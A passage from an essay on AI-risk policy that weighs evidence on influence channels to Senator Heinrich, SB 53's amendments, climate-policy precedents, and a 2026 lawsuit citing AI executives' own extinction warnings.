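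Müller and Spielkamp point to a different channel. In 2022 a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk, placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Müller and Spielkamp say this "demonstrates direct institutional influence channels". The fellowship shows that a channel existed, but not what ideas or wording reached Heinrich through it. He had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is reason enough for his colleagues to have chosen him.

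Company lobbying is a plausible reason for the lighter duties in SB 53, but a list of amendments doesn't show who asked for them. Legislators may also have weakened the bill because they expected another veto.

Climate policy has a longer record than AI policy, so it gives better evidence about causes other than wording. A visible disaster could produce a quick but narrow response. Morgan and colleagues report that when waves flooded the capital of the Maldives in 1987, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution to help the country strengthen its coastal defences. Party politics mattered a great deal in Australia. Island states gave the same warnings to a conservative government, which refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, and to a Labor government, which ratified it as its first act after taking office in 2007.

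Party politics explains less about the United States in the 1990s. In 1997, ten years after one of its committees had compared global warming to nuclear war, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that required emissions cuts from America but not from developing countries. Senators of both parties could evidently accept that the danger was enormous and still refuse to pay for reducing it before their competitors did.

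### Warnings as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They are asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, the complaint cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

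The plaintiffs quote the warnings as part of their case, so the link to the legal action is explicit, but they have yet to win. A statement that AI could cause extinction may help to show that an executive knew of a danger, but it doesn't show that selling the product is an unfair business practice. Many signatories gave no probability, so the defendants can argue that these signatories were describing a remote possibility that deserved research.

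The lawsuit also weakens the theory that such warnings are a safe form of advertising, since companies now have to answer for them in court. Their lawyers may advise executives to say less in future. But SB 53 limits how far they can play down the danger, because it prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, including statements that the danger is small, but an executive who privately expects a catastrophe and publicly denies it could be breaking the law.
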